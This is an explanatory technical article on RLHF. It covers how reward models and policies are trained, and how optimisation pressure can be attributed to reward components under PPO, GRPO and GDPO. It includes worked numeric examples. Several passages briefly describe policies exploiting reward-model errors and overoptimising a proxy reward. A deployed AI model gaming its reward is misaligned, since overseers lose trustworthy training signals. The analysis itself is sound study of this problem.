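# Attributing optimisation pressure to parts of reward models and policies in RLHF

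## How RLHF trains a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give responses that score highly. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are pieces of text.

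Training a policy on a score may make its answers more accurate, but also longer, warmer in tone or more likely to use bulleted lists. The score alone does not show which of these properties raised it. *Optimisation pressure* is the tendency of training updates to move the policy in a given direction. *Attribution* means dividing an outcome, such as a score or an update, among the parts that produced it. Attributing optimisation pressure means working out which parts of the reward signal drive the updates and which parts of the policy those updates change.

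The question matters in practice because the score only approximates what people want. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against the first model only. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged at high reward, where the first model overrated the policy. Something in the first model was pushing the policy towards answers that the second model, trained on the same amount of data, rated lower, and it could not be identified from the scores alone.

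### From demonstrations to a trained policy

The standard RLHF recipe has three steps. It comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers questions instead of merely continuing the text, and it is the starting point for both the reward model and the policy.

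In the second step, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The reward model is trained on pairs of responses from these rankings, with one response in each pair preferred and the other rejected. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy; the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Developers can also skip this step and use a publicly available reward model (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025).

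The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to another 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights. OpenAI could then repeat the second and third steps, using new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), leading models now go through many rounds of training, of which RLHF is one component. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code, so no learned reward model is needed. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, combined the two approaches by using rule-based rewards alongside reward models for general preferences. Policy updates have the same form with either kind of reward, so most of what follows about the policy applies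 to both.

### The preference loss

The reward model usually begins as a copy of the supervised model. OpenAI removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, and trained the network to output one number, the score. In the common design, a small linear layer computes the score by multiplying the internal state at the last token (a word or a fragment of one) by a learned weight vector, the *reward direction*.

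Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of pairwise comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that the chance of one item beating another depends on the difference between the two. For a reward model this gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The symbol $\phi$ stands for the weights of the reward model and $r_\phi(x,y)$ for its score. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset $D$ of comparisons:

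$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Write $\Delta$ for the difference in scores inside the brackets. Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\phi L = -\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\phi$ denotes the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. A step against this gradient raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, and the factor in front sets how strongly. The factor is about 0.12 if the reward model already ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 2, and about 0.88 if it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore cause most of the change in the weights, including pairs that count as wrong only because the human label was a mistake.

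This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, even if the constant varies by prompt. OpenAI used this freedom to shift the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. A score of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and an attribution must account for why one response scored higher than another to the same prompt.

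### The policy gradient

In the third step the aim is to maximise the expected score of the policy's own responses. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. For one prompt the expected score is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r_\phi(x,y)$$

The weights $\theta$ appear in only one place, the probability. The score of a given text is the same number whatever the policy's weights are. Differentiation therefore acts on $\pi_\theta$ alone, and the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ turns the sum back into an average over sampled responses:

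$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r_\phi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes response $y$ more likely, and the score determines how far the weights move in that direction. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the direction is also a sum with one term per token.

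Training can only estimate this average from a limited number of samples, so the estimate is noisy. If every response to a prompt scores between 90 and 100, the raw formula pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and the noise obscures the small score differences that show which responses are better. Subtracting a *baseline*, a reference score for the prompt, from each response's score reduces this noise. The average gradient stays the same because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1, so subtracting the same amount from every score has no effect on average. The response's score minus the baseline is called the *advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

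Most RLHF recipes add a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the supervised model from the first step. With the penalty, as Wang and colleagues derive, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

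The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for drifting from the reference model. The expression in the round brackets is still one number per response, but the penalty part of it does not measure human preferences. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in gradients from ordinary text prediction to repair a loss of performance on standard language tasks. A change in the policy's weights during RLHF may therefore be due to the penalty or to text prediction rather than to the reward model.

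### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a *value function*, an extra network that predicts the reward still to come at each token. Advantages can then differ from one token to the next. PPO also takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses, so the policy drifts away from the version that wrote them. The ratio $\rho_t$, the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the earlier version, measures that drift. For each token PPO maximises

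$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$ and the clip function holds the ratio within a band of width $\varepsilon$ on either side of 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing any gradient once it has become more than 20% likelier. A token can thus belong to a high-scoring response and still exert no pressure at a given step.

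Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced, does without the value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

with $r_i$ the score of that response, $G$ the size of the group and std the standard deviation. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the advantages are roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, whether or not the token had anything to do with the score. If all the scores in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the reward produces no update. If they are nearly equal, the division magnifies small gaps, and it has further effects when developers add several rewards together.

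PPO and GRPO also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO-based RLHF subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages, so the advantages include it. GRPO keeps it as a separate term in the loss and computes advantages from the reward alone, which makes the reward's pressure easier to distinguish from the penalty's. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

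### Where the gradients go

RLHF trains the reward model and the policy with separate gradients. In the second step, gradients from preference data update the reward model's weights. In the third step, PPO and GRPO keep those weights frozen. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm converts the score into an advantage, which multiplies the gradient of the policy's log-probability. No gradient passes from the policy's loss back through the reward model. Lambert's example code makes this explicit by detaching the advantages before they enter the policy's loss, which makes them constants for the gradient computation.

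The derivation above gives the exact gradient of the expected score, and the slope of $r_\phi$ appears nowhere in it. That slope also can't be measured with respect to the policy's output, because the output is a sequence of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by infinitesimal amounts.

Some methods do send gradients through the reward model. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text. Its method adjusts the model's outputs at those positions to raise the reward model's score. Because "sampling breaks differentiability", it has to feed the reward model a smooth substitute for the chosen tokens, and the difference between the two introduces an error. The reward model's internal sensitivities directly affect the update in such a method.

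Under PPO and GRPO, the reward model affects the policy's update only through its scores. For example, one reward model might detect correct reasoning and another might detect length. If the correct answers in a batch happen to be the long ones, and both models give every response the same score, the policy receives exactly the same update from either model. The difference affects training only when the policy writes a response that they score differently, such as a long wrong answer. Inspecting the reward model could reveal the difference earlier, but inspecting the policy's gradients on that batch would not.

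For a single response, the reward model sets only the size and sign of the step, while the policy determines its direction. Over a batch, the advantages weight each response's direction in the sum, so with many varied responses the reward model strongly affects the direction of the total step.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with an implied score, $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Gradient descent on this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the implied score ranks wrongly.

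### Pressure directed and pressure received

When RLHF uses a separate reward model, "attribution" can mean finding which parts of the reward model direct the optimisation pressure or which parts of the policy receive it. The first involves identifying the layers, internal features or training examples that make one response score higher than another. The second involves identifying which weights change and which internal computations work differently as a result.

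Suppose a reward model adds to the score whenever a response contains a bulleted list. To find what directs the resulting optimisation pressure, a researcher would look in the reward model for the components that respond to lists and carry the bonus to the score. Policy training never computes the gradients needed for this, so the researcher has to compute them separately. To find what receives the pressure, the researcher would look in the policy for the weights whose change makes lists more frequent. Training already computes the relevant gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, at every step.

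Finding which part of the reward model rewards a behaviour does not show which part of the policy produces it. The score is the only link between the two networks during training, and they may not even be the same size. OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models for all its policies, partly because training reward models with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Even when both networks started from the same supervised model, they have since been trained differently, so a layer that rewards lists in the reward model may not correspond to the layer that produces them in the policy.

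Researchers have studied reward models less than the policies they are used to train. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, observe that developers tend to treat reward models as disposable intermediaries, although these networks encode human preferences more directly than policies do. They gave ten openly available reward models a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, up to about 256,000 tokens. Models with similar training objectives ranked the tokens substantially differently, so knowing a reward model's training objective is not enough to know what it rewards. The result does not show how far ten policies trained on these models would diverge, because a policy would rarely write most of those one-token answers.

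## Defining and measuring the pressure a reward component exerts

A reward often combines several parts. A developer might add a bonus for short answers to a reward model's score, and researchers can also split the score into contributions from the reward model's layers. When the parts add up to the reward, the policy gradient is exactly the sum of one term per part, and each term measures the pressure that part exerts.

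### The policy gradient as a sum of covariances

Suppose the reward is a sum of parts $c_k$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k c_k(x,y)$$

The policy gradient is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the reward times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in weight space that makes response $y$ more likely. Write $s(x,y)$ for this direction. Statisticians call it the score function, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes, but it has nothing to do with the reward model's score. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

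$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c_k(x,y)\,s(x,y)\big]$$

A part's mean for the prompt, $\bar c_k(x)$, can serve as its baseline. Subtracting it leaves the average unchanged, because the directions $s$ average to zero over the policy's responses, and the result is a covariance:

$$g_k = \mathbb{E}\big[(c_k - \bar c_k)\,s\big] = \text{Cov}(c_k, s), \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \sum_k g_k$$

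*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) derives this form for the whole reward. Covariances add, so it also holds for each part.

The vector $g_k$ has one entry per policy weight. An entry is positive if a small increase in that weight would raise the average of $c_k$. A part exerts pressure only if its value differs between responses the policy gives to the same prompt. A part that adds 5 points to every response may make up most of the score, but it exerts no pressure because a constant has zero covariance with everything. The KL penalty also counts as a part, with $c_k = -\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the same calculation measures how strongly it opposes the rest of the reward.

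Computing each $g_k$ takes one extra backward pass through the policy and no gradient through the reward model. The researcher replaces the advantages in the policy's loss with the centred values of one part, then computes the gradient without updating the weights.

The formula is exact for any split, including a meaningless one. If one part contains a term $h$ and another contains $-h$, both may have large gradients even though $h$ has no effect on training. Two large gradients that nearly cancel may therefore come from a real conflict between two rewards, or only from how someone divided the score.

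### Offsets that preference data leave undetermined

The means $\bar c_k(x)$ have to come from responses to the same prompt, because a reward model's scores are not comparable between prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so any offset $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone cancels, and the loss does not determine it. Suppose a trained reward model scores answers to recipe questions at about 8 points and answers to legal questions at about 2. The comparisons contain no evidence for that 6-point gap, which may come from the network's starting weights or from how it generalises. Some developers add a small penalty that draws scores towards zero, as in the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. This penalty sets the offset by convention and adds no information about people's preferences.

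The offset doesn't change the expected policy gradient either, because $b(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. The policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so it can't gain the extra 6 points by writing about recipes.

Attributing the raw score can still mislead. A researcher who pools scores from all prompts might find that words like "oven" correlate with high scores and conclude that these words raise the score. A researcher who splits the score by layer might attribute most of the reward to the layer that carries the offset. Subtracting each part's mean over responses to the same prompt removes both errors.

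### An example with four responses

For example, a prompt might have four possible responses, each with probability 1/4. The reward has three parts: 1 point for a correct answer, 2 points for a long one, and 5 points for every response.

| Response | Correctness | Length | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Long, correct | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
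| Long, wrong | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The policy is a softmax with one logit per response. A logit is an adjustable number, and the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The derivative of $\log \pi_i$ with respect to logit $j$ is $1-\pi_j$ when $i=j$ and $-\pi_j$ otherwise. Putting this into the covariance gives a simple rule for entry $j$ of the gradient:

$$g_{k,j} = \pi_j\,(c_{k,j} - \bar c_k)$$

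Correctness averages 0.5, so its gradient for a correct response is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The other entries are calculated the same way. The last column gives the squared norm, which is the sum of the squared entries.

| Part | Short, correct | Long, correct | Short, wrong | Long, wrong | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Length | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
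| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −0.125 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |

The constant supplies 5 of the 6.5 points in the average score, or 77%, but exerts no pressure. The length reward supplies 80% of the squared norm of the total gradient. It varies twice as much as the correctness reward, so its squared contribution is four times as large.

Training on this reward lowers the logit of the short correct answer. Correctness raises it by 0.125 per unit of learning rate, but length lowers it by 0.25. The logit of the long wrong answer rises because the effect of length outweighs that of correctness there too.

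### When two parts push in the same direction

The squared norms of the parts add up to the squared norm of the total only because the two gradients are at right angles: in this example, correct answers are no longer on average than wrong ones. Now suppose that both correct answers are long and both wrong answers are short, so the length reward is (2, 2, 0, 0). Its gradient becomes (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which is exactly twice the correctness gradient. The squared norm of the total is

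$$\|g_c + g_l\|^2 = \|g_c\|^2 + \|g_l\|^2 + 2\,g_c\cdot g_l = 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5625$$

where $g_c$ and $g_l$ are the correctness and length gradients. The cross term, 0.25 of the 0.5625, belongs to neither part, because it would vanish if either were removed. A researcher can halve it between them, which gives correctness a third of the total and length two thirds, but that is a convention. "What percentage of the pressure comes from length?" has no single answer here.

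The products $g_j \cdot g_k$ do answer a more specific question, namely how much the pressure from one part changes the average of another. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta \sum_j g_j$. Since $g_k$ is the gradient of the average of $c_k$, the change in that average is approximately

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[c_k] \approx \eta \sum_j g_k \cdot g_j$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one part. The table applies this to three versions of the length reward, with the responses in the same order as before.

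| Length reward | $g_c \cdot g_c$ | $g_c \cdot g_l$ | $g_l \cdot g_l$ | Predicted change in average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0, 2) | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 η |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 η |
| (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0.0625 | −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.0625 η |

In the second row, the length reward produces two thirds of the first-step gain in correctness. Most of the gain would therefore happen without the correctness reward, though someone watching correctness rise during training would naturally credit that reward. In the third row, the wrong answers are the long ones, and the policy becomes less correct even though the reward includes a point for correctness.

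These predictions hold for small steps. In the second row, a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.679, a gain of 0.179 against a predicted 0.1875. With a learning rate of 4, the predicted gain is 0.75, which would put the probability above 1, and the actual gain is 0.453.

A real policy shares its weights between prompts, so gradients from different prompts also have non-zero inner products. A length reward on one prompt can therefore change correctness on another.

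### What the formula leaves out

Clipping can make a constant reward component exert pressure. The policy in training usually differs a little from the policy that wrote the responses. Developers often generate text and compute gradients with separate software, and Han and Hu point out that the two can give different token probabilities even with identical model weights. Responses may also be several updates old. The standard correction weights each response by its current probability divided by its probability when it was written. For a long response, this ratio is a product of many token ratios and can become extreme, so developers clip it. After clipping, the weighted directions no longer average to zero.

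Suppose the four responses came from the uniform policy, but the current policy gives the short correct answer a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. The ratios are 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. If the developer caps them at 1.2, the constant 5 contributes a gradient of (−0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so a reward that every response receives makes the short correct answer less likely.

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant again. Han and Hu show that this fully fixes the problem when one ratio weights the whole response. When each token has its own capped ratio, the remaining gradient is still biased in general, and the developer also has to subtract the average weighted direction at each token position.

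In PPO, whether clipping removes a token from the update depends partly on the sign of the token's advantage, which comes from the total reward. In the first example, length turns the short correct answer's advantage from positive to negative, which changes the clipping limit that applies to its tokens. A researcher therefore has to use the total reward to find which tokens remain in the update before computing any part's gradient. GRPO also makes each part's contribution depend on the total reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards.

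Adam, the optimiser used in the *Good Teacher* experiments and in most language model training, divides each weight's recent average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step the two are nearly equal in magnitude, so every weight moves by about the same amount, and the gradient's sign sets the direction. In the first example, the total gradient (−0.125, 0.375, −0.375, 0.125) becomes a step of (−η, η, −η, η), the same step the length reward alone would have produced. The predicted gain in correctness is zero, whereas plain gradient ascent would have given 0.0625 η. Researchers can include Adam's scale factors in the products, but all the parts together determine those factors, so removing one part also changes how Adam scales the others.

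Sampling adds noise. With $G$ responses to a prompt, the natural estimate of $g_k$ is the sample covariance

$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (c_{k,i} - \bar c_k)\,s_i$$

where $\bar c_k$ is now the mean over the group. These estimates still add up exactly to the estimate for the whole reward. Han and Hu show that RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group, computes exactly this quantity. So does Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, up to a constant factor.

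For the first example, their variance formula gives the estimated correctness gradient an expected squared error of 0.052 with four independently sampled responses, compared with a true squared norm of 0.0625. With 64 responses, the error falls to 0.002. Noise also inflates estimated squared norms, because errors in either direction add to them. With four responses, the estimate averages about 0.115, almost twice the true value. Even a part with no real effect would appear to exert pressure. Taking the inner product of gradients estimated from two independent groups of responses removes this bias.

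A better baseline can reduce the noise, though sources disagree on which is best. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected reward for the prompt as the best baseline. Han and Hu's derivation shows that this holds only if the reward is uncorrelated with the squared norm of $s$. In language models, the reward and the squared norm both tend to grow with response length, so the best baseline is often higher than the expected reward. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also derives a baseline that accounts for gradient size. Without clipping, the choice of baseline affects only how many samples a reliable estimate needs.

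The gradients also describe only the current policy, and the shares can change greatly during training. Suppose the policy in the first example has learned to write long answers 95% of the time, with right and wrong answers still equally common. The squared norm of the length gradient is now about 0.009 and that of the correctness gradient about 0.113, so the share due to length has fallen from 80% to 7%. The length gradient is small because nearly every answer already earns the length reward. A researcher who examined only this late policy would miss that the length reward had changed it most. To attribute the changes over a whole training run, the researcher has to recompute the gradients at intervals during training and add up the changes they predict.

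### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The covariance form also limits how much pressure a reward can exert. A covariance can't be large if one of its two quantities barely varies, so the norm of $g_k$ is at most the standard deviation of $c_k$ times the root-mean-square norm of $s$. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al.) extends this reasoning from a single step to how long training takes. It defines reward variance as the variance of the reward over the policy's responses to one prompt.

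The main theorem shows that the average of any chosen reward, including the true one, takes at least a constant times $V^{-1/3}$ to rise by a fixed amount, where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The constant depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitively the policy's outputs respond to its weights. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

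Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly, regardless of the size of the gaps between their scores. If the correctness reward in the example gave 0.001 points instead of 1, it would rank answers just as well, but its gradient would be a thousand times smaller. For softmax policies with one logit per response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true reward arbitrarily slowly. An almost entirely inaccurate model can improve it quickly if it scores one good response far above all the others.

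The test used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy and ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the ground truth in place of human judges. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth was the ground truth with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This model still ranked every pair of responses to a prompt correctly, but its reward variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained models. The trained models ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly.

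The perfectly accurate model raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models did better than training on the ground truth, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, the gains from a trained reward model levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy exploited its errors. However, the sixth model is an artificial case because its reward exerted almost no pressure on half of the prompts. Comparing it with the other models is therefore close to comparing training on half of the prompts with training on all of them.

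After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in ground truth. In four further set-ups, with a smaller policy and changes to the data, the ground truth or the scaling, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.94 for the training reward but only 0.26 to 0.41 for ground truth. Each correlation rests on only a handful of reward models. These results fit the covariance formula, in which variance limits the strength of the pressure but does not determine its direction.

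Tests with four public reward models show the same difference. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in its own score. Training a policy based on Pythia-1B with it raised that score by 0.47 but the ground-truth reward by only 0.11. With GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had lower variance and higher accuracy, the reward model's own score rose by 0.32 and the ground-truth reward by 0.18. The best reward model also depended on the policy, because variance is computed over the responses each policy tends to generate.

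Razin and colleagues put reward models on one scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts. That standard deviation includes differences between prompts, so a model with widely scattered prompt offsets would seem to have low variance within prompts. In one of the further set-ups, they divided instead by the typical spread within a prompt, which offsets can't affect. The original variance figures still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in training reward. But scaling by within-prompt spread gives every model the same average variance at the start of training, so differences in average variance can't explain that correlation. How the variance is distributed over prompts may matter too.

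Raising the reward variance artificially may not help. Multiplying all rewards by a constant $a$ multiplies the variance by $a^2$, but it also amplifies the sampling noise, and it did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. *ReDit* (2025) proposes adding random noise to rewards that take only a few values, and reports faster convergence and better results. Noise drawn independently of the response has zero covariance with $s$, so it adds nothing to the expected policy gradient. The benefit, if real, must have another source, perhaps random updates on groups whose responses would otherwise all get the same reward.

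Reward variance at the start of training can also be a poor guide to later progress. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a case where the true reward has higher initial variance than a flawed one but trains the policy more slowly. Under the true reward, the policy first settles on a mediocre response. Nearly all its samples are then the same, so the reward variance collapses and progress towards the best response stalls. The flawed reward scores the mediocre response too low, so the policy moves directly to the best one.

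## Separating the effects of several reward terms

A reward is easiest to split when developers built it as a weighted sum of terms. For example, a program might check whether an answer is correct, a reward model might score its style, and a third signal might predict whether users will like it. Every response then has a separate number for each term, so nobody has to look inside a network to find the parts. A term's influence depends on its weight, but just as much on how widely it varies among responses to the same prompt and how it correlates with the other terms.

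### Why a weight does not measure influence

Let $c_k = w_k r_k$ be reward term $k$ multiplied by its weight, and let $R$ be the sum of these weighted terms. With $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ as the group's mean and standard deviation of $R$, GRPO's advantage for response $i$ splits into one part per term:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} = \sum_k \frac{c_{k,i} - \bar c_k}{\sigma_R}$$

All the terms share one denominator, which depends on all of them:

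$$\sigma_R^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} \rho_{kl}\,\sigma_k\,\sigma_l$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of weighted term $k$ within the group, and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between terms $k$ and $l$. A term with a weight of 0.1 whose raw scores span 50 points has more influence than a term with a weight of 1 whose raw scores span 1 point.

In the four-response example, the total rewards are 6, 8, 5 and 7. Their mean is 6.5 and their standard deviation is 1.12, which gives advantages of about −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45. The correctness term contributes ±0.45 to each advantage, and the length term contributes ±0.89. The table repeats the calculation for the three versions of the length reward from the previous section.

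| Length reward | Correlation with correctness | $\sigma_R$ | Size of correctness part | Size of length part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0, 2) | 0 | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| (0, 0, 2, 2) | −1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The correctness reward has the same weight and spread in every row, but its part of the advantage triples between the second row and the third. In the third row the two terms nearly cancel, so the totals differ by only one point. GRPO then scales this small difference up to a full-sized update towards the wrong answers. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that the same effect can turn noise into large advantages when two terms oppose each other.

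*MO-GRPO* (2025) measures a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage. In the first row these correlations are 0.45 for correctness and 0.89 for length. Their squares, 0.2 and 0.8, match the shares of the squared gradient norm calculated earlier. In the second row, however, both correlations are 1, so each term appears to account for everything. A share that always adds up to 1 is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\text{Cov}(c_k, R)}{\sigma_R^2}$$

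It gives correctness a share of 0.2 in the first row, 1/3 in the second and −1 in the third. A negative share means that the term opposes the total.

### GDPO: normalising each term first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose a version of GRPO that removes the differences in spread. GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, and it comes from the chip company NVIDIA. It computes the advantages in three steps:

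1. For each reward term, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation of that term.
2. Multiply the results by the weights and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

The third step stops the advantages from growing as developers add more terms. Without it, some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge.

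In the four-response example, correctness becomes (1, 1, −1, −1) and length becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1). The constant term has no spread, so it contributes zero as long as the code adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. The sum is (0, 2, −2, 0). If this group were the whole batch, the third step would divide by 1.41 and give (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0).

The short correct answer and the long wrong answer now receive the same advantage, whereas GRPO favoured the long wrong answer. GDPO has in effect doubled the weight of correctness relative to length. It keeps the pattern of each term's rewards across the group but discards their scale, so the developer's choice to give 2 points for length and 1 for correctness is lost. A developer who intended that ratio has to restore it through the weights in the second step.

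NVIDIA's own argument for GDPO is that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose a prompt has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 (with the sample standard deviation). If the second response earns both rewards, GRPO's advantages stay the same, while GDPO's double to −1.41 and 1.41. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that GRPO can't distinguish between responses with the same total reward, however different their individual rewards are.

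GDPO also produces ties, in different places, as the four-response example shows. With equal weights, it doesn't separate three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The normalised values of one reward are the exact negatives of the other's, so every advantage is still zero. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO does separate such responses, which each total 1 but earn the point from different rewards.

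GDPO did better overall in the experiments. In a tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, average accuracy on a public leaderboard's tests was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. On average, 80.7% of outputs had the right format with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, and none of the resulting model's outputs had the right format. This is likely because removing the division changes the balance between prompts, though not between terms within a group, which are all rescaled equally. When all the responses to a prompt are equally correct and differ only in format, the total reward varies little, and the division makes the format signal large enough to matter.

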